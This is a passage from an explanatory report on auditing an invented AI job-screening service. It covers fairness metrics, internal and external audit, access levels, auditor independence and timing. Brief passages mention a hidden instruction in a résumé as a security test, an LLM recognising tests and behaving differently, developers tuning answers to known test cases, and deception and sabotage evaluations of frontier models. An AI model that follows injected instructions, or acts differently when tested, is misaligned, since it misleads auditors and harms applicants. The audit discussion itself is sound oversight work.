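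To avoid such misunderstandings, Hase wanted the provider, the auditor and the users of the report to agree on what the auditor would assure and how strongly. He also warned against asking for too much, because the provider has to create and store documents for the audit, and excessive monitoring could use up the savings that made AI attractive.

Applicants usually have no part in this agreement. The Japan Deep Learning Association reports that participants in the session expected consumers to get an explanation and accept terms of use rather than receive a guarantee. This may be reasonable for a shopping app, but someone who needs a job can hardly refuse the employer's terms.

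Auditors can at least write more clearly. The Compact article advises them to specify which components they examined, against which criteria and for what period, and to avoid implying certainty about future performance. In the example above, it would have helped to add the sentence "We did not compare the service's selection rates for men and women." But a reader who sees only a SOC 2 logo on the provider's website would still not see that sentence.

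### Choosing what to prove

The auditor and the client must also choose what the audit should establish. The Institute for Future Initiatives calls these choices "proof propositions" and gives five examples that raise particular issues for AI. The questions below apply them to the screening service.

| Proposition | Question about controls | Question about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Must staff compare selection rates before each release? | Does the service shortlist men and women at similar rates? |
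| Transparency | Does the provider keep the model and settings behind each score? | Does the same application get the same score again? |
| Safety | Who can stop the service if it starts to harm applicants? | Does it stop and call a recruiter when a recording is unreadable? |
| Security | Who can alter the training data? | Does a hidden instruction in a résumé change the result? |
| Privacy | How can applicants have a false assessment corrected? | Does the service stop using the false information afterwards? |

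According to the Institute, the existing SOC 2 criteria partly cover security and privacy, but auditors need new criteria for much of the rest.

A good result on one proposition may hide a bad result on another. The Institute points out that a hiring model could accurately identify excellent employees who stay with the company and still make discriminatory judgments. Making a model more accurate may also make its decisions harder for people to account for. An employer who asks for an audit of whether the service is "trustworthy" therefore needs to define the term rather than leave that to the auditor.

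### Two definitions of fairness

Even "fair" is too vague. The Institute for Future Initiatives mentions two common measures of fairness between groups. Statistical parity requires the service to select the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires it to select the same share of qualified people in each group and the same share of unqualified people in each group.

Suppose everyone agrees on which of the 2,000 applicants are qualified. Half of the men are qualified but only 30% of the women are, perhaps because the employer advertised where fewer qualified women would see the job.

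| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 350 (70%) | 210 (70%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 700 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 50 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| Total shortlisted | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

The service satisfies equalized odds exactly, because qualified women have the same chance of a positive decision as qualified men, and unqualified women have the same chance as unqualified men. Yet it fails statistical parity, with the same ratio of 0.70 as before.

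The provider could fix the ratio by lowering the cutoff for women until the service shortlists 400 of them. Suppose these are 270 of the 300 qualified women and 130 of the 700 unqualified ones. A qualified woman then has a 90% chance of being shortlisted and a qualified man only 70%, so the service fails equalized odds. It also treats a man and a woman with the same score differently, which conflicts with treating similar individuals alike.

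More accurate predictions would not solve this. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people whom the service selects, and *f* the share of unqualified people whom it selects. The group's overall selection rate is:

*s* = *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*

If *t* and *f* are the same for men and women, the difference between their selection rates is:

(*q* for men − *q* for women) × (*t* − *f*) = (0.50 − 0.30) × (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.12

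This is the 12-point gap. It disappears only if the two groups have the same share of qualified applicants or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the service cannot tell qualified people from unqualified ones. A perfect service, with *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, would have a 20-point gap.

Neither measure is obviously right. Statistical parity ignores qualifications, while equalized odds relies on someone's judgment of who is qualified. If that judgment comes from past managers who underrated women, a service can satisfy equalized odds and still repeat their prejudice. As with the threshold for the employer's pilot, someone has to choose a measure before the audit and be able to defend it.

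The law may not provide a stable answer either. Participants in the 2020 session noted that ideas of fairness differ between countries, and could not say whether auditors should use Japanese or global criteria. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to withdraw its guidelines containing the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review, and National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives a projected final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

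Employers would still be liable under federal law for practices that disproportionately exclude a group if the guidelines were withdrawn, according to the National Law Review. But an auditor whose criterion is "compliance with the EEOC guidelines" might be testing against a rule that no longer exists. It is safer to write the ratio and the method of calculation into the criteria.

### What tests of behaviour can miss

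Small groups are as much of a problem here as in the retraining test. If only 50 men and 50 women had applied and the service had shortlisted 20 men and 14 women, the ratio would still have been 0.70, but the auditor could not have ruled out chance.

The auditor may also lack information about the applicants. According to Bot Mutiny, the company in the Workday case says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it. An auditor can partly get around this by varying the signs of age on test résumés, as Castleman and colleagues did with race and gender, but would not learn what happened to the real applicants.

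The job applications used in a test may not resemble real ones, and customers may use the service in different ways. Workday told the court that its three disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data. It also said that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. Auditors of a service like this would need to know which configuration they were testing.

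Even the choice of cutoff can decide whether a service passes. Suppose that men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the cutoff in the example selects 40% of men and 28% of women. With the same model, the ratio changes as the employer moves the cutoff:

| Cutoff | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 70% | 0.87 |
| As in the example | 40% | 28% | 0.70 |
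| Strict | 10% | 5% | 0.54 |

A provider could truthfully report a ratio of 0.87 to an employer who then sets a strict cutoff and gets 0.54. The auditor should therefore test the cutoffs that employers use.

An LLM may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so test applications should look like real ones and arrive the same way.

### Combining the two

For each criterion, the Compact article pairs a check of controls with a test of behaviour or a technical inspection. Its example is an audit of an invented loan service. For fairness, the auditor reads the company's policies on training data and bias, then compares approval rates between groups. For reliability, the auditor checks that staff keep performance logs up to date, then reruns old loan applications. For security, the auditor reviews access controls and encryption, then inspects five to ten examples of how the company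 handled data.

Auditing both the provider's controls and the service's behaviour is better than auditing only one, but an auditor can do both without connecting the findings. For example, an auditor might confirm that a lender has a fairness policy and then find unequal approval rates without learning why the policy failed to prevent them.

A tighter design would make the behaviour test one of the provider's own controls. Before each release, the provider of the screening service would have to calculate the selection ratio on an agreed set of applications, at several cutoffs, and hold back any version with a ratio below 0.80. The auditor would check the records for whether staff did this every time. In the earlier example, the auditor would have looked for a ratio as well as a signature in each of the 25 files.

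The auditor would also repeat the calculation for a few versions, using applications that the provider had not seen. They might choose the release that introduced a new LLM, because it carries the most risk, and two others at random. If the auditor's results are close to the provider's, its figures for the other versions become more credible. If the provider recorded 0.86 and the auditor gets 0.70, the auditor needs to find out whether the provider used unrepresentative applications, made a mistake or changed the figures. Until then, they cannot rely on the records of the other versions and should test more of them.

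The auditor should still write separate conclusions on the controls and on the versions of the service they tested. Neither conclusion would cover what happens after an employer sets its own cutoff and its recruiters begin to override the service. Someone has to examine the employer's shortlists to find that out.

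## How internal and external audit differ and how they could work together

The employer's internal auditors can examine its shortlists without outside permission. They can also sit with recruiters to learn how often and why recruiters override the service. But a rejected applicant has little reason to trust a favourable report from the employer's own staff, and will probably never see it. An external auditor is easier to believe, but usually starts later and has less access.

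| | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to | The board or its audit committee | The client and the intended readers |
| Usual questions | Any important risk, including whether the service is worth its cost | Whether a system or a claim meets agreed criteria, but generally not whether it is worth its cost |
| Access | In principle all records, systems and staff, from the planning stage | Whatever the contract or the law allows, often only after release |
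| Main readers | Board and managers | Customers, regulators, investors and sometimes the public |
| Payment | Salaries, or a fee if the company outsources the work | Usually a fee from the audited company |
| Liability | Mainly to the employer | Possible claims from the client and from people who relied on the report |
| Power to publish | None without the company's consent | Depends on the contract or the law |

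### Independence in mind and in appearance

An auditor is independent in mind if no personal interest or outside pressure affects their judgment. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable person who knew the facts would have no good reason to doubt that. For example, an auditor whose sister runs the human resources department may judge its screening service fairly, but other people can't be sure of it.

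The Japanese code of ethics for accountants requires both kinds of independence in external audits, according to the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives. The rule for internal audit is slightly different and requires the department to be independent and its members to be objective. Since nobody can inspect an auditor's mind, most detailed rules deal with things others can check, such as shareholdings, fees and previous jobs.

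Ghanem and Al-Bander want to grade auditors' independence from 0 to 3 instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. People who review their own work get 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation that the audited company pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the audited company appoints and pays them and they have enforceable rights of access.

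They grade an audit on who controls the auditor, what evidence it relies on, and what technology it shares with the audited system, and the lowest of the three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit. An outside firm may score 2 for who controls it, but if it relies on logs that the provider could have altered, the audit gets no more than 1. The rule is harsh, but it stops a company from using a respected auditor's name to make up for weak evidence.

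### The three lines

Large organisations often divide responsibility for risk into three "lines", which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) describes in its *Three Lines Model*. The first line is the people who do the work and manage its risks, such as the recruiters who use the screening service. The second line is the specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them, such as a compliance officer who compares men's and women's selection rates every month. The third line is internal audit, which checks how well the other two manage the risks.

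All three work at the same time, so internal auditors do not have to wait for the compliance officer to finish. The compliance officer is part of management and, in the IIA's words, "never fully independent from management". Internal auditors answer to the board, which hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and can meet the head without managers present. Internal auditors must not give assurance on anything they run or have recently run. If the head of internal audit also manages compliance, the board must have someone else audit compliance.

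These protections depend on the board, and the IIA's model allows the chief executive to sit on the board and even chair it. If a company's founder is both chief executive and chair, an internal auditor who criticises the founder's favourite product is still reporting to the founder.

Even with a strong board, internal auditors are independent of management but not of the organisation. IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) makes this distinction for audits of company accounts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, likewise consider internal audit alone too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance about the companies that build the most capable AI. A board can therefore reasonably rely on an internal audit report even though an applicant would be right to doubt it.

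### SMACTR, an early design for internal audit

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for auditing an AI product inside the company building it. They called it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. To illustrate it, they invented a consulting company with two clients. One wants a tool for screening reports of child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles.

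In the scoping stage, the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could harm, but barely examine the system itself. The product team gives them its requirements and states which ethical principles it accepts. The auditors then write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's effects on society.

Mapping means finding out who is building the product and interviewing them. The auditors also begin a list of possible failures, using a safety engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. A false alarm from the abuse tool could break up a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The photo booth might only fail to recognise the smiles of some autistic people or of people from cultures where smiling habits differ.

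During artifact collection, the auditors check that the necessary documents exist. These include a datasheet, which describes where the training data came from, and a model card, which describes the model's intended use and how well it works for different groups. The datasheet for the photo booth shows that only about 22% of the people in the training pictures were over 46.

The auditors then test the product by trying to make it fail, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The photo booth's makers might retrain the model on more varied faces and release it, while the company might cancel the abuse tool.

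Akoshima's auditor begins with the value of using AI, whereas SMACTR begins with the people the AI could hurt. An employer buying the screening service needs both, because a service can be useful but unfair, or harmless but useless. Both methods start early enough for the company to abandon the project before release, while an external auditor who arrives after release is too late to prevent it.

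SMACTR also allows auditors to write missing documents themselves or have the product team write them afterwards. Late documents may help the engineers, but they are weak evidence, and auditors cannot impartially check the ones they wrote. Raji and colleagues also leave open how closely results for different groups must match. The company chooses the principles, so a product could meet them even if outsiders would have chosen stricter ones. Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn against audits that merely protect its reputation.

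### A proposal for frontier AI companies

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) apply internal audit to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These companies already obtain security certificates and let outsiders test particular models. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone gives assurance on the whole organisation, including how it decides to release a model. They also wrote for a legal reason, which is that developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how the company manages its most serious risks.

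Their first question is what the auditors should cover. They distinguish three levels:

- The model, including whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves.
- The surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents.
- Governance, such as who may approve a release and who can stop it.

An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence about its dangers, but it costs the most and goes out of date fastest. Governance is the cheapest to audit and changes slowly, but an auditor may find good policies and miss what is happening on the servers. Gomez and colleagues mention Equifax, an American credit bureau, which had risk registers and written procedures but failed to fix known weaknesses that attackers exploited in 2017.

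Gomez and colleagues then consider whether employees or an outside firm should do the internal audit. Employees know the company and can examine secret material without taking it outside. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and has to be given more of its secrets. They favour a mixture, in which a head of internal audit inside the company brings in specialists for particular jobs. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did between 2018 and 2024, when it moved from fully outsourced internal audit to a mixture and then to a largely in-house team.

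The internal auditors also need information, which Gomez and colleagues sort into four types. The examples from the screening service are invented.

| Type | Example | What the auditor cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation chart and board minutes | Who is responsible for a release |
| Procedural | The written release procedure | Whether the procedure is well designed |
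| Operational | Interviews and incident records | Whether staff follow the procedure |
| Technical | The model, its logs and its test results | Whether the model and automated controls work as staff believe |

Internal auditors normally expect access to everything they need, but a thief who copied a frontier model's parameters could do great harm. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest safeguards such as monitored sessions, time limits and isolated rooms. If the company still withholds technical evidence, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

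The head of internal audit would report to the board, which would also approve the audit plan. The proposal is sensible, but it compares options based on practice in other industries and does not test them, so it provides no evidence of how often an internal auditor would succeed in delaying a profitable release.

### Early access, pressure and secrecy

Suppose the provider's internal auditor finds in March that a new version of the screening service shortlists women at 0.70 times the rate for men. The sales department wants to release this version in April for a large customer. The internal auditor has found the fault before it affected anyone, while engineers can still change the training data. An external auditor hired in September could not do this. Colleagues may also talk more openly to the internal auditor, who will not publish what they say.

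The board may hold back the release, or it may accept the risk, in which case no employer or applicant will hear about the finding. The auditor can record an objection but cannot publish it, and may reasonably worry that objecting will hurt their chances of promotion.

Ghanem and Al-Bander try to quantify this kind of weakness. In their model, a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, with a second agent of the same model family helping the audit team, reveals only 5.9% of the faults it could have seen. That figure depends partly on their assumption that the internal team reports a fault 60% of the time. They did not measure this rate, and it could be much higher in a company with a good board.

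Companies should keep internal audit despite the pressure on it, because early access is valuable. Keeping findings secret is harder to justify, since outsiders must take the board's word even if it promises to act on every finding. The board could agree beforehand to tell customers about certain findings, such as a selection ratio below 0.80 in a released version. To hide such a result, managers would then have to break that promise rather than just say nothing.

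### How much an outside auditor needs to see

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on audits of AI within larger systems and found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so there are few practical examples to follow.

An outside auditor can have three main kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine and alter the model itself, including its parameters and internal calculations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as training data, code, documents and internal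 test results.

They give several reasons why outputs are not enough. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss a rare failure. The auditor also cannot tell which part of the system produced a result. If the screening service does not follow an instruction hidden in a résumé, the model may have resisted it or a filter may have removed it, and the provider might later switch off the filter. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

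An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes in the input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

Looking inside a model may provide evidence that something is absent, which is very hard to get from outputs. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that flatters users according to their politics. An auditor could train a simple classifier to guess from the model's internal activity whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier could do this, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to those views. An auditor could use the same method to look for an applicant's sex inside the screening model. But if one classifier failed, that would not prove the information was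 absent, and if it succeeded, the auditor would still not know whether the model used it.

Documents and interviews help an auditor find causes. An auditor of the screening service can calculate the ratio of 0.70 from outputs alone, but to learn that the training labels came from managers who underrated women, they need the labelling records or someone who remembers how the labelling was done.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, but also discusses when stronger access is needed. Black-box access provides concrete evidence about the system under audit, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues also consider output tests useful, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

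Companies have a serious objection to deeper access, because a leak could give competitors their trade secrets or give criminals a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection. The auditor can run analyses through an interface that prevents copying the model, though it needs careful design because some combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. The auditor can also work at the developer's offices, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Finally, contracts and laws can penalize auditors who reveal secrets.

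Brundage and colleagues add that a secure testing environment should prevent the company from watching the tests. Otherwise its engineers could prepare the model for the next audit. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets, but only with small models not in commercial use.

Some outside auditors of leading models have now had more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues had earlier written that, as far as the public knew, such audits had been essentially black-box. Gomez and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received limited access to the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. METR used interviews and written answers to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, but mostly did not inspect the most sensitive evidence directly.

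For the screening service, an auditor should probably ask for access to outputs first, then to documents and staff, and only then to the model's internals. A provider that rents its LLM may not have these internals, but it can still show how it chose the LLM, who labelled the data and what its engineers found in their own tests. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count this against it, as auditors do elsewhere.

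### Who pays

The audited company usually chooses and pays the external auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that paying the same fee whatever the result is not a sufficient safeguard. The auditor may still hope for next year's contract, and an auditor of frontier models may also need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. Suppose a small audit firm earns $2 million a year, including $400,000 from the screening provider. That is 20% of its income, so losing the provider could lead to layoffs. A large accounting firm would hardly notice the loss, but it may want to sell the provider consulting services worth much more than the audit.

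Brundage and colleagues recommend separating audits from consulting, making auditors disclose financial ties, and requiring a waiting period when people move between audit firms and the companies they examine. They also recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit. This rule is hard to follow in AI because many experts have worked for the leading developers and hold their shares, so Brundage and colleagues would let some of these experts help as subcontractors if they disclose their holdings.

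A better remedy would be for someone other than the audited company to choose and pay the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compares audit systems in several industries, notes that whether the audited party pays typically depends on whether the auditor is a public agency, as for nursing homes, or a private party, as for children's toys. All the systems it compares in which the audited company both chooses and pays the auditor have some form of auditor accreditation.

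Insurers could also pay for audits, or a regulator could pay for them from a levy on the industry. An insurer that will have to cover the damage has a good reason to want an accurate audit. But applicants who never learn why they were rejected make no claims, so an insurer might care less about them than about a data breach. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and did not recommend any one of them.

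### Too few people with the right skills

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Companies can find an ordinary security auditor much more easily than someone who can judge attacks on a model.

Auditing the screening service takes a different mixture of skills. The auditors have to understand the statistics, the software, employment law and how recruiters work, and one person will rarely know all this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit, because otherwise each specialist may assume that another has checked the difficult part. They also suggest training university researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

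According to the Japan Deep Learning Association, participants in the 2020 session in Japan wanted internal auditors of business departments to learn about AI too. Those departments now use AI in their work, so a company can't leave it to the people who audit computer systems. This may be quicker for an employer, because it is probably easier to teach an experienced recruitment auditor to question a pass rate than to find an AI researcher who knows how recruiters get around a rule.

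### Liability when an approved system causes harm

Like the Tokyo group, Brundage and colleagues worry that liability will deter auditors, who are much smaller than the companies they examine. Auditors may avoid the riskiest systems, where people need them most. Even the audited company might sue if an honest but unfavourable report lowered its share price.

One answer is a "safe harbour", a law that protects people who meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who act in good faith, follow established practice and handle secrets responsibly. They reject blanket immunity because it could leave a victim with nobody to sue. For example, if a court found that the screening service had discriminated, the provider might blame the auditor's favourable report while the auditor claimed immunity.

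The provider should therefore remain liable for its service even after a favourable audit. The auditor should be liable for careless work, such as signing a report on 3,000 test applications after running only 300, but not for every fault that a proper test missed by chance. Courts will find this distinction hard to apply until auditors agree on what a proper test involves.

Companies can protect auditors from retaliation without a new law. They can promise in writing that anyone who tests their systems in good faith will not be sued or lose their account.

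### How financial auditors rely on internal auditors

External auditors of company accounts have long used the work of internal auditors instead of repeating all of it. The IAASB allows this under ISA 610, but does not require it. The external auditor first has to answer three questions:

- Do the internal auditors' position and the company's policies support their objectivity?
- Are they competent?
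- Do they work systematically and control the quality of their work?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the external auditor cannot use the internal auditors' work. Even if all three answers are yes, external auditors must do more of the work themselves where it needs more judgment or carries a higher risk of serious error. They must also read the internal auditors' reports, check that the evidence supports the conclusions, and repeat some of the work. The external auditor alone is responsible for the final opinion, even when it relies on the internal auditors' work.

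Internal auditors may also work directly under the external auditor's supervision, which the standard calls direct assistance. The company must promise in writing not to interfere. While assisting, the internal auditors may not make important judgments, help decide how far the external auditor should rely on them, or check work that they have reported, or will report, to their own managers or board.

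Some countries restrict or forbid direct assistance. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, permits it but prohibits a firm from providing both outsourced internal audit and external audit to the same client. That prohibition matters for the outsourced version of Gomez and colleagues' proposal, because a firm that an AI company hired for both jobs would be relying on its own work.

### Dividing the work on the screening service

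ISA 610 covers audits of financial statements, but its method can be adapted to AI services. Tomoharu Hase expected that internal and external auditors would probably have to cooperate on AI, because an external auditor may arrive too late for the provider to correct some faults.

Suppose the employer runs its pilot in spring and hires an external auditor in September. (The details are invented.) The employer's internal auditors have access to the pilot and the shortlists. The provider has its own internal auditors, who examine new versions of the service. They could divide the work with the external auditor like this:

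| Task | Internal auditors | External auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the pilot | Employer's team watches it and records any departures from the plan | Questions the observers and some recruiters, and recalculates the results |
| Keeping the evidence | Each team saves its records at the time | Holds proof of what the files contained and checks for gaps |
| Checking release approvals | Provider's team checks every release | Checks a random sample again |
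| Testing for unequal treatment | Provider's team tests each new version | Designs and runs a separate test |
| Reaching a conclusion | Each team reports to its own board | Decides alone and signs the report |

The pilot is the hardest part to audit because nobody can repeat it exactly. In September, the external auditor can recalculate the pass rates from the 800 interview results, but cannot tell from them whether recruiters moved promising applicants into one group. An internal auditor who was present for the pilot in spring can describe how the employer divided the applicants and whether the interviewers knew each applicant's group. The external auditor may use this account as evidence, but should decide independently whether a loss of two percentage points was a reasonable limit and whether 400 interviews per group were enough.

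For this to work, human resources should not be the only department with a copy of the results. On the day the pilot ends, the internal auditor can calculate a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number. The external auditor may not have a contract yet, so the employer can deposit the code with an outside record-keeper. In September, the auditor calculates the code again and compares it with the deposited one. If they match, nobody has changed the file since spring, although the original entries may still have been wrong.

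A file that looks complete may also leave people out. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to come with a statement of whether the observation finished, which population it covers, and what was excluded and why. If recruiters dropped 30 applicants whose recordings failed, the internal auditor should note this in spring, because everyone may have forgotten them by September.

It is safer to rely on internal auditors for release approvals, because checking a date and a signature takes little judgment. Suppose the provider's team checks all 300 releases and reports that every one had approval, but has overlooked 15 that did not. If the external auditor rechecks a random 30, there is about a 20% chance that the sample will include none of the 15. With a random 60, the chance falls to about 3%. The external auditor can therefore save a great deal of work by rechecking a sample, but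 five or ten files would be too few to give much evidence that the internal team's report is correct.

The external auditor should do most of the testing for unequal treatment, because choosing the applications, groups and cutoff takes judgment and the provider has an interest in the outcome. Internal tests are still useful for deciding which versions to examine first.

### Where reliance would defeat independence

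A second auditor adds less if they use the first auditor's test. Suppose the internal and external auditors would each miss 30% of the faults in the screening service. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula for the chance that two reviewers miss the same fault. If each has a probability *p* of missing it and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the chance is:

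*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or about 20%. At a correlation of 1, both miss 30%, and the employer has paid for a second audit that found nothing more. The correlation is probably higher if the external auditor borrows the internal auditor's applications, software and list of possible faults. The external auditor should therefore write down what to test before reading the internal results, and then check those results for anything they forgot to test.

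The external auditor also cannot rely on internal auditors to assess their own earlier decisions. If the employer's internal auditor suggested the limit of two percentage points, the external auditor should not rely mainly on that person's word that the limit was sensible. The same applies if the head of internal audit runs the compliance team that was supposed to notice unequal selection rates.

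Some questions concern the internal auditors' own superiors. If the external auditor suspects that the provider's chief executive hid the ratio of 0.70 from customers, asking the internal auditors to collect the evidence would put their jobs at risk and might warn the chief executive. The external auditor should instead get the test records directly from the systems that store them and interview the engineers without a manager or an internal auditor present.

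## When to audit an AI service

According to the Japan Deep Learning Association, Tomoharu Hase said in the 2020 session that a provider cannot respond if someone points out bias or badly collected training data after the system is complete. For example, an external auditor may discover that managers underrated women when they labelled the training data, but by then the provider has built the service on those labels. Hase also found it hard to say at which stage an audit firm should become involved.

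A provider can often still fix a problem found after release, but doing so takes much more work. Suppose, using invented figures, that it has 50,000 past job applications, each labelled by one manager. While the managers are still labelling, a second person could recheck 2,000 applications in about 100 hours, at three minutes each, and notice bias in the labels. Relabelling all 50,000 after release would take 2,500 hours. By then the service will already have rejected real applicants, and if staff have deleted the interview recordings, there may be nothing left to relabel.

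An early audit has the opposite weakness. An auditor who tests the service in December, before its January release, learns very little about the model the provider will train in June. No single date avoids both problems, so the auditor has to decide what to examine at each stage of the service's life.

### Four phases

The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives divides that life into four phases. The table shows where auditors normally come in.

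| Phase | What happens | Internal auditors | External auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New development | Planning, a pilot, the decision whether to proceed, development, testing and release | Can start during planning | Usually start after development |
| Functional change or additional development | Staff repeat as many of those steps as the change requires | Can examine a change before release | Usually see the records later |
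| Operation | Staff run the service, watch for errors and deal with failures | Can examine it at any time | Do most of their work here, normally once a year |
| Disposal | Staff shut the service down, dispose of its data and programs, and inform users | Can check the plan before anyone deletes anything | May cover it in an audit of the provider's controls |

Monthly retraining can belong to more than one phase. The Institute expects frequent functional changes because models lose accuracy as data shifts, but it accepts that such changes can count as part of operation. The label matters if the provider requires test results and a manager's approval for a "change" but not for "operation". An auditor should find out early which steps staff repeat each time they retrain the model.

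Disposal is easy to forget, but an applicant may complain about a rejection months after the provider has withdrawn the service. To investigate, an auditor would need the old model and the application. The provider may also have a duty to delete applicants' data, so someone has to decide what to keep, and for how long, before deletion starts.

### Twelve versions in the report, none of them in use

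Suppose the provider releases a newly trained model on the first day of every month, starting with version 1 on 1 January 2026. An auditor examines the provider's controls for the whole of 2026 and tests the behaviour of three versions. The report comes out two months after the end of the period, on 28 February 2027. (All details are invented.)

| Question | Versions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Which versions did the provider release during the period? | 1 to 12 | 12 |
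| Which versions did the auditor test? | 3, 7 and 12 | 3 |
| Which version is in use when the report comes out? | 14 | 1, which the auditor did not examine |
| Which versions will customers use until the next annual report? | 14 to 26 | 13, none of which the report covers |

Version 12 went out of use on 1 January, eight weeks before customers could read the audit report on it. Writing the report faster would help only a little, because even if the auditor had finished by 15 January, customers would already have been using version 13, which the report does not cover.

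The opinion on controls is more useful to these readers than the three behaviour tests, because the provider probably followed the same release procedure in February, though the auditor has not concluded that it did. Retraining less often would also help. If the provider retrained only every July, customers reading the report in February 2027 would be using the July 2026 model, which the auditor could have tested.

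### Watching early and looking back

An auditor who observes the planning and the pilot can catch the labelling fault while it is still easy to correct. The Institute for Future Initiatives suggests that internal auditors use this stage to make later audits easier, and that external audits may also need to cover planning and pilots. Auditing at this stage would have improved version 1 in the example, but would have provided no information about version 14.

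Early observation also costs money when a project fails. If an employer tries ten AI products and keeps three, and pays an external auditor to attend every pilot, most of the fee will go towards products it drops. Internal auditors can attend for less money. The external auditor could come only for steps that are hard to repeat, such as the first week of labelling.

The Institute describes an alternative, the retrospective audit, in which the auditor starts with the released service and examines the earlier testing, development, pilot and planning. An auditor with a stored copy of version 3 can test it just as well in February 2027 as in March 2026. Choosing the versions after the year has ended also prevents the provider from knowing in advance which ones to prepare. But the auditor can only read the labelling instructions, not observe whether the managers followed them, and still finds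 any fault in the labels late.

### Fixed dates and triggers

The Institute for Future Initiatives considers yearly audits the norm, partly because companies can schedule them alongside their other audits. It adds that AI changes quickly and that some services may need a different frequency, depending on their risk.

More frequent tests reduce the number of people a fault affects. Suppose 2,000 people apply through the service each month, and a fault is equally likely to appear at any time. With one test a year, the fault would last six months on average before the next test and affect 12,000 applicants. Quarterly tests, which the AI agent standard AIUC-1 requires, would cut this to six weeks and 3,000 applicants. Both estimates assume that the test finds the fault.

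If audits happen on fixed dates, nobody has to judge whether something important enough to trigger one has happened. But the provider knows when the auditor is coming and could postpone a risky update until after the audit. The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing some of the dates at random.

A company can also agree to call the auditor whenever it makes a material change. For the screening service, the list might include a new LLM, a new kind of training data or a new type of job. If version 14 used a new LLM, the auditor would test that version before its release. Drift needs a different trigger, because no one has changed anything. The parties could agree, for example, to call the auditor if the selection ratio is below 0.80 in any month.

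It is hard to define how large a change must be to require a new audit. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question for the European Commission's research service in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They propose comparing the old and new models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. An easier method is to estimate the change from the amount of computation or data used in the modification. They leave the threshold open because they consider it a legal and policy question rather than a technical one.

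It would be dangerous to use the amount of training data and computation as the only trigger for an audit. If a script swapped the "hired" and "rejected" labels in the training records, the provider would use as much data and computation as usual, but the new model could be much worse.

Audit triggers also depend on the provider's honesty, because its staff decide whether a change counts as a trigger. The auditor should receive a record of every release, including those that did not trigger an audit, and check a sample.

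### Continuous auditing

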